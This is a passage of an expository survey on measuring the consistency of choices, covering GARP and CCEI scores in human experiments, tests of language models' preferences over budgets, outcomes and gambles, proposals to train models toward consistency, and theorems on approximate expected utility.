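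One participant scored 0.943 on the ordinary CCEI and 0.928 on the second standard, but only 0.660 on expected utility. In nearly every round he put almost equal amounts in A and C, so his payoff hardly depended on the unknown probabilities. This is ambiguity aversion, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Suppose someone buys more of B than of A even though A is cheaper. If she maximises expected utility, she must think that A's chance is below 1/3. If she also buys more of B than of C when C is cheaper, she must think that C's chance is below 1/3 too. But the two chances add up to 2/3, so they can't both be below 1/3. Her choices can still satisfy GARP, because each basket may have been too expensive when she bought the other.

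A small change to expected utility accounts for some of this behaviour. Let m be the smaller of the amounts in A and C, and M the larger. The modified utility is

⅔α·u(m) + ⅓u(B) + ⅔(1 − α)·u(M).

With α = 1/2 this is ordinary expected utility, and a higher α puts more weight on the worse of the two uncertain outcomes. Choosing the best α for the participant who favoured equal amounts raises his score from 0.660 to 0.852. For most people the best α was close to 1/2, typically a little above it. If we score each person by either this model or the third standard, whichever fits better, half exceed 0.9, compared with 29% for expected utility.

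In a companion experiment, 168 people did the three-account task knowing that every account had a 1/3 chance of paying. They were about as consistent as the people who did not know the probabilities. The median CCEI was 0.968 with known probabilities and 0.964 with unknown ones, and statistical tests found no significant difference between the two groups on either the CCEI or the expected utility score.

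In the group with known probabilities, the drop from the third standard to expected utility was about a fifth as large as the drop from a perfect score to the third standard. Most of the failure therefore came from inconsistent rankings and dominated choices, which the usual alternatives to expected utility also rule out. Violations of independence, the axiom that Allais's problems test, accounted for little of it. That may be partly due to the task, since every account had a 1/3 chance of paying and nobody faced a one-in-a-hundred chance like the one in Allais's example. In the group with unknown probabilities, the drop from the second standard to expected utility was larger than the drop from a perfect score to the second standard for 80 of the 154 participants, and smaller for the other 74.

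### How wrong would the probabilities have to be?

All these scores work by shrinking budgets. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2022), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, argue that this is the wrong way to measure distance from expected utility, which is about how people respond to relative prices. If two accounts pay with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, an expected utility maximiser who puts something in both satisfies

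μ₁u′(x₁) / μ₂u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂,

where u′(x) is the value of one more point when she already has x. Their index lets her hold different beliefs about the probabilities in each round, and measures how wrong those beliefs have to be. An index of e means that the ratio μ₁/μ₂ that she acts on never has to be more than 1 + e times the true ratio, or less than 1/(1 + e) times it. A score of 0 means that she maximises expected utility exactly.

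The index assumes risk aversion, so for the participant who bought 40 points in the first account at a price of 2 and 20 in the second at a price of 1, an extra point is worth no more when she has 40 than when she has 20. If both accounts were equally likely to pay out, she should therefore not pay more for a point in the first than in the second. She paid twice as much, so she acted as if the first account were at least twice as likely to pay out, which gives e = 1.

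She might instead have misread the prices by a factor of two, or got twice as much utility as usual from the first account in that round. Echenique and colleagues prove that the index is the same whether we perturb beliefs, prices or utilities, because each perturbation multiplies the same equation by the same factor. We therefore cannot tell from the index which error a person made. Apart from its scale, the index is the same as de Clippel and Rozen's measure of mismatched trade-offs, restricted to risk-averse expected utility.

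Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 3,724 people in three experiments, the Dutch one and two with American panels. About a fifth (795) had a CCEI of 1, but only five were exactly consistent with risk-averse expected utility. The median index was 2.73 in the Dutch sample and 2.53 and 2.08 in the American ones. For the median Dutch participant's choices to fit risk-averse expected utility, the ratio of the probabilities had to be wrong by a factor of 3.7 in some round, which is like treating a fair coin as if one side came up 79% of the time.

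The index depends on a person's worst choice and ignores how much she lost by it, so a high index can come from a mistake that hardly mattered. One American participant divided the points almost equally every time. He had a perfect CCEI and a perfect score (to three decimal places) on a version of the CCEI for expected utility, but his index was 4.39 because he put slightly more in the more expensive account in 64% of the rounds. If points in one account cost four times as much, someone who holds 30.1 of them and 30 of the cheaper ones must act as if the expensive account were four times as likely to pay, although she would gain almost nothing by correcting the mistake. Conversely, another participant had a fairly good index of 0.62 but scored only 0.70 on the expected utility version of the CCEI.

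Echenique and colleagues also tested whether misread prices could explain the departures. They assumed errors large enough to matter but small enough that a participant might not notice them. Even under the assumptions that produced the most rejections, they rejected expected utility for only 30% of the Dutch participants, and for 11% and 21% of participants in the two American samples. These figures are sensitive to the assumed size of the errors. The test also presumes that people maximise expected utility, so weak evidence is not enough to reject the theory.

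### What does a high score prove?

Someone who ignores prices altogether might get a good score by luck. To check for this, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 simulating consumers who choose at random from the same budgets and counting how many violate GARP. The share that violate it is called the power of the test.

The two-day example with apples and pears has very little power. Only a third of each day's budget line consists of baskets the shopper could also have afforded on the other day, so picking a random point on each line violates GARP only one time in nine.

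The laboratory tasks are much more demanding. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, simulated participants by resampling real choices. About 92% of these simulated participants violated GARP in a 20-choice task, and more than 99.9% did in a 40-choice task. Real people usually violate GARP too, so comparing scores is more informative. The experimenters at Berkeley used a CCEI of 0.90 as their cut-off because most of their simulated random choosers scored below it.

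Choosing uniformly at random is a low bar, however. Echenique and colleagues found that, on their index, real participants were closer to expected utility than simulated ones who chose this way. But simulated participants who chose at random only among options that respect dominance came substantially closer than typical real participants. With two equally likely accounts, respecting dominance means never putting more in the more expensive account.

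Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, propose reversing the burden of proof by presuming that a consumer ignores prices unless her choices provide evidence that she doesn't. Their test keeps her budgets fixed and shuffles the proportions in which she bought the goods, so that Monday's budget might get Friday's mix of apples and pears. If prices never influenced her, every arrangement was equally likely, including the real one. The p-value is the share of all these arrangements with a CCEI at least as high as hers. In one of their examples, a consumer makes nine choices and has a CCEI of 0.984. About 2.5% of the 362,880 possible arrangements have a CCEI at least that high, so we can reject random choice at the 5% level but, despite her high score, not at the 1% level.

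The shopper's two choices can be rearranged in only one other way. If she had bought only apples on Monday, and one part apples to two parts pears on Friday, she would have had two kilos of apples on Monday and half a kilo of apples with a kilo of pears on Friday. Those purchases satisfy GARP, so shuffling her choices makes them look more rational. With only two purchases, the p-value can never be below 1/2. The test soon becomes more powerful as the number of choices grows. When Cherchye and colleagues simulated consumers with two goods and a guaranteed CCEI of at least 0.99, the test detected 55% of them from eight choices at the 10% level, and nearly all of them from 20.

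The test doesn't work for people who always buy goods in the same proportions. Someone who eats two slices of bread with every slice of cheese has sensible preferences, but shuffling her proportions changes nothing because they are always the same. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that more of any good always makes a consumer better off. A similar problem arises with one participant in Dembo and colleagues' data, who always put nearly equal amounts in all three accounts and scored 0.965 on expected utility. He may have been extremely averse to risk, or he may have split the money this way to avoid thinking about prices.

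In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that a test with more goods is easier to pass, even though there are more trade-offs to get right. Suppose the fruit shop also sells plums, whose price doubles between Monday and Friday, like that of apples. A shopper can afford her Monday basket on Friday only if at least two thirds of her Monday spending went on pears, the only fruit that became cheaper. If she divides her budget at random, with every division equally likely, this has probability 1/9, down from 1/3 with two fruits. She can afford her Friday basket on Monday if at most a third of her Friday spending went on pears, which has probability 5/9. The chance of a violation is the product, 5/81, or about 6%, compared with 11% with two fruits. In Crawford and Tian's own example, a third good raises the share of possible choices that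 satisfy GARP from 82% to 95%.

The general argument is similar. Any cycle includes a basket that the shopper could have afforded on another occasion, even though the average price across all goods was higher then relative to her budget. That is possible only if she spent heavily on the goods that were cheaper on that other occasion. With many goods, nearly all ways of dividing a budget spread it thinly, so few concentrate enough spending on those goods to allow a cycle. Crawford and Tian show that, for a fixed number of purchases, the probability of a violation shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying. A near-perfect score on a few shopping trips with hundreds of goods is therefore very weak evidence of utility maximisation.

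Consistent choices don't require human reasoning either. Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) had rhesus monkeys choose repeatedly between bundles of two liquids. They varied the amounts to find how much of one liquid a monkey would give up for more of the other, then drew curves through the bundles it chose equally often. The curves did not cross, and they predicted choices that the researchers had not used to draw them. The monkeys' preferences were also transitive. The monkeys' choices varied when the same options were repeated, so these preferences describe how often a monkey chose each bundle.

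### Is consistency a trait?

Many economists treat the CCEI as a measure of a person's general ability to make good decisions. The best-known evidence is that people with higher scores in the Dutch panel were richer. Choi and colleagues compared households with similar incomes, education and family structure, and found that household wealth was 15–19% higher when the person in charge of the finances had a CCEI one standard deviation higher. The main estimate is based on 517 households, and adding further controls, such as income in earlier years, barely changed it. The young scored 5.1 percentage points higher on average than the old, and people with high incomes scored 3.3 points higher than those with low incomes. Younger people were also closer to expected utility by Echenique and colleagues' index in all three samples.

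If consistency is a stable trait, a person who scores well once should score well again. Nitsch and colleagues checked this in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. They measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from error. By the usual standards, reliability below 0.5 is poor and between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate. In their own experiments, people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. When participants repeated the same task within a session, the reliability of the CCEI ranged from 0.28 to 0.63. Between versions of the task that differed only in how the options appeared on screen, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.41.

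Scores from the published datasets were no more reliable. Nitsch and colleagues split each person's choices in half and compared the two scores. Reliability was 0.50 for the Dutch panel and 0.41 for the data that Dembo and colleagues reanalysed. These figures somewhat understate the reliability of the full tests, because half a test is less reliable than a whole one. But making a test longer doesn't solve the problem alone. In one of the new experiments, 97 participants came back five months later, and reliability was 0.51 even with 80 choices on each occasion.

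Nitsch and colleagues think the scores are unreliable mainly because people differ too little. If nearly everyone scores between 0.90 and 1, even small errors can scramble the ranking. They doubt that noise from careless choices explains it, because neither consistency nor reliability improved when they let participants revise some of their choices. The average score predicted a person's next score about twice as well as her own previous score did. This supports modelling people in general as approximate utility maximisers, but makes it hard to tell which of them are more rational. The low reliability doesn't refute the link with wealth, since random errors in a score usually make such a link look weaker than it is.

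Chen and colleagues asked whether people who are consistent in an experiment are also consistent when they shop. They started with 6,144 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China who had bought both meat and vegetables every month for two years. Of these, 1,055 agreed to make 22 choices between risky accounts. Their consistency scores in the experiment did not correlate with their scores in the supermarket, whether the researchers measured consistency with the CCEI, Houtman-Maks, money pump or minimum cost index.

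Low reliability alone probably doesn't explain this. Measurement error multiplies the correlation between two scores by roughly √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. If the reliability were 0.5 in the experiment and only 0.2 in the supermarket, a true correlation of 0.6 would still show up as about 0.19. With 1,055 people, chance typically moves a correlation by only about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.19 would be hard to miss.

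However, the supermarket scores may partly reflect how prices were calculated. Chen and colleagues calculated each customer's meat price from the average shelf price per kilo of the meat she bought that month, so a family that switches from chicken to beef appears to face more expensive meat even if no shelf price has changed. Seasons, promotions and the time of day also affected how consistent customers looked, while scores in the experiment depended more on cognitive ability, practice and the use of simple rules.

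Scores from similar settings agreed to some extent. Another 302 customers made choices about risk, sharing money and food, and their scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated, most strongly between risk and sharing. Within the supermarket, correlations between scores for different types of food and different years were generally low, but they rose when the researchers made stronger assumptions about the form of customers' preferences. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of separate skills, much as psychologists came to distinguish several kinds of intelligence.

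## How close do language models come?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take the same tests as people. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, sharing money and food. According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), GPT-3.5's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four kinds of task, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

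A very simple program can get such a score. One that always spends half the budget on each good is perfectly consistent, because that rule maximises the product of the two quantities. One that spends everything on the cheaper good is also perfectly consistent. Andrews points out that the tests also used fairly few budgets, and suggests richer tests. Adding goods would not be enough, since Crawford and Tian proved that more goods make GARP easier to satisfy. A harder test needs many more budgets, and fatigue doesn't limit how many a model can answer.

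### Preferences over states of the world

Later researchers asked models about much more than budgets. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, usually ten times per question, and swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model prefers x to y with probability

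Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The further apart the averages, the more predictable the choice.

Larger models came closer to ideal utility maximisation. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. As models grew, the utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

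In choices over time, larger models were further from the ideal than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later. Exponential discounting fitted the larger models' choices worse than the smaller models', and hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience fades with delay, fitted them better. This pattern violates stationarity, as people's choices often do.

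The low rate of cycles is also less impressive than it looks, because cycles are most likely among outcomes with nearly equal utility, and three outcomes picked at random from such a varied list are usually far apart. Even a very noisy agent can rank outcomes as different as a parrot, a cure for a disease and a war.

### A harder test

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested closer comparisons. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each outcome from Mazeika and colleagues, varying a single property. Each outcome's versions formed a ladder, which might run from a very deep recession to a very mild one. They kept 100 ladders whose order GPT-5.5 could reproduce.

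The models then compared each rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model passes for a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a higher rung less often than a lower one. On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time. When they compared two rungs directly, they preferred the higher one 97.3% of the time, so they had not misunderstood the ladders. A model might therefore prefer rung 5 to rung 4, yet choose rung 5 less often against the same alternative.

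| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, helped five of these six models. Size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest. GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, Mini, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of the time. Stronger models have since appeared, so these scores may understate how consistent current models are.

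One dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If dips are independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 59.5% means that only about one step in twelve goes wrong. The dips are also mostly small, since the closest curve without reversals accounts for 93% of the variation on average. But a flat curve passes, so a model that ignored the ladder would score 100%. Opus 4.6 has notably flat curves. With reasoning on, it showed a statistically clear trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration, so its top score may partly reflect indifference to the property that varied.

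Ajayi and colleagues also found that models with reasoning passed 89% of the time on life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. However, life and species has only four ladders, personal freedom has three, and religion, another weak category, has one.

### Gambles and portfolios

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four expected utility axioms directly. For completeness, they asked each question with the options in both orders and counted a violation if the order changed the choice. For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 and a lottery that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent agent switches to the lottery only once. For independence, they mixed two options with the same third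 lottery and checked whether the preference between them stayed the same. Models that reasoned satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't.

The continuity and independence scores are weak evidence about the models' own preferences, because the prompts told the models to maximise money. In Tak and colleagues' example for independence, one option gives a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both give $10 otherwise. The first option dominates the second, so the second has none of the appeal that leads people to violate independence in Allais's problems.

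Later tasks left out this instruction, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning still behaved much like an agent that maximises expected money. It switched from a sure sum to a gamble at about the point where the gamble paid more on average. Most of the models also strongly preferred an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls to one with an unknown mixture. This resembles the ambiguity aversion Ellsberg described. However, red was the winning colour in both urns, so a belief that the unknown urn held fewer red balls would also explain the preference.

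*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) separates how models respond to what is at stake from how they respond to the way it is presented. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and answered with a single letter. A language model gives each possible next word a score u and picks it with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ controls the randomness. For the seven models with openly available weights, Buchanan and Foster could read these scores directly and see how strongly a model favoured each option.

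After correction for the order of the options, all twelve models always favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Eleven ranked triples of portfolios consistently at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time.

The models did much worse at ignoring features that should not matter. When the same portfolio was shown as both A and B, most models strongly favoured one letter, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet gave one letter nearly all the probability. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others often changed the odds between the original two. For half of the models, the average score corresponds to a change by a factor of about three or more. However, stable odds are required by this particular model of noise, not by the independence axiom, and a change from 1,000:1 to 300:1 would hardly affect what a model chooses.

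Position also mattered mainly in close calls. Buchanan and Foster swapped the two portfolios and counted how often an open model chose the same letter both times. It never did so in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better, but it did in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk and in 42% of those between portfolios of about equal utility. These results support Mazeika and colleagues, who argue that a model that has to pick a letter expresses indifference by always answering "A". They average over both orders and record a tie, while Tak and colleagues count the same behaviour as a violation of completeness. Such scoring decisions explain part of the disagreement about how coherent models are.

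When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain themselves before answering, position bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of being in the favoured position rose from at most 4.5 percentage points of expected return to about 14. These models do not normally reason before answering, which may be why the result differs from those of Tak and of Ajayi and their colleagues.

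### What counts as one agent?

A language model can answer as many different people, depending on its instructions, and people can differ in their preferences without any of them being inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and fitted a utility function to each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Pooling all the answers would make the model look as erratic as Echenique's shoppers with their Jekyll and Hyde selves, even if its answers in each role were consistent.

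Andrews recommends giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing its consistency only within that role. Some roles change a model's preferences without making them contradictory. For example, when Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever odds they offered. But a role can also make a model less consistent. Andrews cites a 2025 finding by Wen that personas such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

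Andrews counts it as a violation if a model answers differently when a choice is reworded, since what is at stake has not changed. How often this happens seems to depend on the model. When Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors and relabelled the options, the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed.

Buchanan and Foster found much larger effects in some smaller models. They describe a model's attitude to risk with the utility function

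V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more risk aversion. For Ministral 3 8B, β was 0.0114 with the original wording and 0.0043 when the same information came as a compact list. Suppose it must choose between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. With the original wording, the utilities are about 4.5 and −1.4, so it should take the safer portfolio. With the compact list they are about 5.4 and 5.7, so it should take the riskier one. Each wording on its own would suggest a fairly orderly investor.

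It isn't always clear whether a new wording is only a paraphrase. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports how often models kept their decisions in moral dilemmas when researchers added a note naming the values behind each action. Larger models were typically more stable. A model that had already considered those values learned nothing new from the note and should not have changed its decision, but a change may have been reasonable if the model had overlooked them.

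### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using inconsistency as a training signal. A developer would generate choice problems, collect a model's answers, and penalise the model according to how far those answers are from being rationalisable. For budget problems, the penalty would be 1 − CCEI. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the test only compares the model's choices with each other. Afriat's theorem also guarantees that the test detects any set of choices that can't be rationalised.

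Andrews prefers the CCEI to the money pump index, which can jump when choices change slightly. The CCEI gives a perfect score to some borderline violations of GARP, but Andrews proves that these occur with probability zero if the developer draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the model always spends its whole budget.

A second penalty, based on a condition that Echenique and Saito published in 2015, tests whether choices fit expected utility with some fixed beliefs and risk aversion. Suppose an agent divides points between two accounts, A and B, only one of which will pay. When A costs 2 per point and B costs 1, it buys 30 points in A and 20 in B. Later, with a larger budget and the prices swapped, it buys 100 in A and 110 in B. These choices satisfy GARP, because the second basket was too expensive the first time. But a risk-averse agent buys more points in the more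 expensive account only if it thinks that account is more likely to pay. The first choice implies that the agent thinks A is at least twice as likely to pay as B, and the second implies the reverse.

Andrews measures the violation by multiplying the larger payoff in each comparison by the same factor and lowering that factor until the contradiction disappears. In this example, it disappears at 100/110, or about 0.91, which reduces 110 to 100. The penalty is therefore about 0.09, although 1 − CCEI is zero. Andrews knew of no study that had applied this kind of test to language models. A third penalty applies to the probabilities a model states.

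*Revealed Rationality* contains proofs but no training runs. The closest evidence comes from Buchanan and Foster, who trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0001 and another to have a β of 0.0045. On portfolios outside the training data, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456, and both versions treated identical portfolios almost equally. But Buchanan and Foster chose the utility function, whereas Andrews's penalties do not specify one. A model could therefore learn to avoid the budget penalty by spending half its money on each good, whatever the goods are.

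Andrews regards the penalties as a supplement to other kinds of training, and warns that a perfectly coherent model may have terrible beliefs or goals. For example, Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A penalty for inconsistency would not discourage a model from applying that exchange rate consistently.

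## Does an agent that almost obeys the expected utility axioms almost maximise expected utility?

Penalising a model for inconsistency may reduce its violations but not eliminate them. Whether this brings the model closer to the ideal depends on whether a small violation of an axiom guarantees a nearby expected utility function. Chambers and Echenique prove that it does for an agent that ranks all lotteries in one consistent order and whose preferences over mixtures of them violate the axioms only slightly. They start from a simpler problem related to Allais's hundred-ticket problem.

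### A violation that two percentage points repair

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave people two choices, with prizes in Israeli pounds:

- A, an 80% chance of 4,000, or B, 3,000 for certain
- C, a 20% chance of 4,000, or D, a 25% chance of 3,000

In the first choice 80% took B, and in the second 65% took C, so at least 45% must have taken both. Let winning nothing have utility 0 and winning 4,000 have utility 1. An expected utility maximiser takes B only if the utility of 3,000 is at least 0.8. She takes C only if 0.25 times that utility is at most 0.2, which means the utility is at most 0.8. She can therefore take both only if the utility of 3,000 is exactly 0.8, which makes her indifferent in both choices. Anyone who strictly prefers B to A and C to D violates independence, because C is a 25% chance of playing A and D is a 25% chance of getting B.

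Economists call this the common ratio effect, since the second problem multiplies both chances of winning by the same number. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reviewed 143 experimental designs and found the effect more often when that number was low and the middle prize was close to the top one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, re-examined the same designs with a test meant to withstand noise in people's choices, and found the effect in 41% of them and its reverse in 7%.

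Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly. Chambers and Echenique use a later version of it. In this version, a chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, is worth g(p)·x^0.54, where

g(p) = a / (a + b)^(1/0.74), with a = p^0.74 and b = (1 − p)^0.74.

If we rescale these values so that 4,000 for certain is worth 1, B is worth 0.856 and A 0.700, while C is worth 0.251 and D 0.249. An agent with these values makes both of the popular choices, but only just prefers C to D. If we raise the chance of winning in D from 25% to 27%, its value rises to 0.262 and the agent prefers D to C, as independence requires. Chambers and Echenique conclude that a correction of 0.02 reconciles these choices with independence.

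By their own formula, 25.3% would be enough. That figure depends on estimates of prospect theory's parameters, which vary a great deal. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 such estimates from 166 papers. With its averages, the conflict disappears at about 27.3%, so the repair is small either way.

### Measuring the violation everywhere

A correction for four lotteries reveals little about the rest, so the theorem needs a measure of violation that covers every lottery. Suppose that an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that its best and worst lotteries are sure prizes, and that it always prefers a higher chance of the best prize in a lottery between those two. Each lottery is then exactly as good, for the agent, as some chance of the best prize with the worst prize otherwise. We call that chance the lottery's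 equivalent chance. For example, if the best prize is 4,000, the worst is nothing, and the agent finds 3,000 for certain exactly as good as a 90% chance of 4,000, then the equivalent chance of 3,000 is 0.9.

An expected utility maximiser averages equivalent chances. If 3,000 has an equivalent chance of 0.9, a coin flip between 3,000 and nothing must have one of 0.45. The axiom that requires this is called reduction of compound lotteries, and Chambers and Echenique relax it. Suppose that p has equivalent chance α₀, q has α₁, and the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q has α. Under ε-reduction of compound lotteries,

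|α − (λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁)| < ε.

With ε = 0.02, the agent may treat the coin flip as being as good as any chance of 4,000 between 43% and 47%.

Their Theorem 1 states that an agent who satisfies ε-reduction and the other conditions has a utility function u that lies close to an expected utility function ℓ. Both functions run from 0 to 1, and they agree on every sure prize. For a lottery p with k possible prizes,

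|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (k − 1)ε.

If there are n prizes altogether, the distance δ between the two functions is therefore below (n − 1)ε. With three prizes and ε = 0.02, δ is below 0.04.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof defines the utility u of a lottery as its equivalent chance. Continuity ensures that each lottery has an equivalent chance, and the preference for higher chances of the best prize ensures that it has only one. That preference also ensures that a better lottery has a higher u, so u represents the agent's preferences. The expected utility function is ℓ(p) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), the average of the sure prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

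For a mixture of two lotteries, the numbers α₀, α₁ and α in the axiom are just u(p), u(q) and u of the mixture. The axiom therefore already bounds the error:

|u(λp + (1 − λ)q) − λu(p) − (1 − λ)u(q)| < ε.

If p and q are sure prizes, then λu(p) + (1 − λ)u(q) is the expected utility of the mixture, so the theorem holds for lotteries with two prizes.

We can treat a lottery with three prizes, where the first has probability x₁, as a mixture of the first prize and a lottery q over the other two. Splitting it this way introduces an error below ε. Replacing u(q) with the expected utility of its two prizes introduces another error below ε, which we multiply by 1 − x₁ because q comes up only with that probability. The total error is therefore below 2ε. Each further prize adds at most another ε, so the error for k prizes is below (k − 1)ε.

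Conversely, if a utility function for the agent lies within ε of an expected utility function, with both on the shared scale, the agent satisfies 4ε-reduction. Comparing a lottery with its equivalent chance means switching between the two functions twice, with an error of up to ε each time. The mixture therefore contributes an error of up to 2ε, and the errors for its parts average to at most another 2ε. If utilities are equivalent chances, as in the proof, the bound falls to 2ε. So an agent that is very close to expected utility can't badly violate reduction.

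### How quickly the error grows

The bound in Theorem 1 can be tightened. By definition, u is exact for any lottery between the best and worst prizes, so we can treat those two prizes as a single lottery. With three prizes, we then only need to mix this lottery with the middle prize, so δ is below ε rather than just below 2ε. With n prizes, the same argument gives a bound of (n − 2)ε.

For lotteries with many prizes, it also helps to split the prizes more evenly. Each split introduces an error of at most ε, weighted by the probability that the draw reaches that split, so the total error is at most ε times the average number of splits before only one prize is left. As in a guessing game with yes-or-no questions, it is better to halve the possibilities than to rule them out one by one. With ten equally likely prizes, we can isolate six after three splits and the other four after four, for an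 average of 3.4.

Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2002), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants*, work out the largest possible error for functions that violate convexity by at most a fixed amount. Applying their result to u − ℓ and then to ℓ − u shows that, with ten prizes, δ is at most 3.4ε whatever their probabilities, compared with 9ε from Theorem 1. If ε = 0.02, the new bound is 0.068 and Theorem 1's is 0.18. Theorem 1's bound grows in proportion to the number of prizes, while the new bound grows roughly with the logarithm of that number.

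### What the agent loses

A nearby expected utility function matters for choice because maximising one of two nearby functions nearly maximises the other. Suppose that u and ℓ differ by at most δ. The agent maximises u and picks x, while y would have been best according to ℓ. The loss in expected utility is

ℓ(y) − ℓ(x) = [ℓ(y) − u(y)] + [u(y) − u(x)] + [u(x) − ℓ(x)].

The first and last brackets are each at most δ. The middle bracket is at most 0, because the agent would have picked y if u(y) were higher. So the agent loses at most 2δ of expected utility, which makes it an approximate maximiser. With three prizes and ε = 0.02, the loss is below 0.08 by Theorem 1 and below 0.04 by the shortcut above.

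The same argument works with the functions swapped, so if an adviser maximises ℓ on the agent's behalf, the agent loses at most 2δ, measured by its own utility function. Chambers and Echenique suggest that this could make expected utility attractive to a limited agent, because it is a weighted sum and so is easy to compute. An agent willing to settle for nearly the best could use it in place of its own more complicated preferences.

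Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves a related result for groups. A planner ranks lotteries by her own expected utility function. If every member of the group likes lottery x at least as much as lottery y, her utility for x must be no more than ε below her utility for y. Nascimento proves that she satisfies this condition if and only if her function is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. So in a group of one, if choosing what the member prefers never lowers the planner's utility by more than ε, her utility function must be within ε/2 of some rescaled version of his. The number of prizes doesn't matter here because the planner already maximises expected utility exactly.

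Economists are often suspicious of approximate maximisation because it depends on a utility scale. Theorem 1 partly addresses this concern, because an experimenter could measure equivalent chances by offering the agent a series of choices and finding where it switches.

The scale still depends on the worst prize. If that prize were death, a guarantee that the agent loses at most 0.01 might allow any choice between sums of money. To learn anything about those choices, we would have to apply the theorem to lotteries over money alone, with ε measured on that narrower scale.

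### Starting from independence

Most economists consider independence, not reduction, the central axiom of expected utility, so Chambers and Echenique prove a second theorem using a relaxed version, ε-independence. If lotteries p and q are equally good, ε-independence requires that any mixture of p with a third lottery r is exactly as good as some mixture of q and r in which q's share differs from p's by less than ε. When this axiom holds, δ is below n²ε, where n is the number of prizes (Theorem 2).

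This is a much weaker guarantee. With three prizes and ε = 0.02, δ is below 0.18. With ten prizes the bound is 2. Two functions that run from 0 to 1 can't differ by more than 1, so at this ε the bound is useless with eight or more prizes. The bound grows quickly because the proof replaces every prize with an equally good lottery between the best prize and the worst. Each replacement may shift every prize's probability by up to ε, so after n replacements each of the n probabilities may be off by nε.

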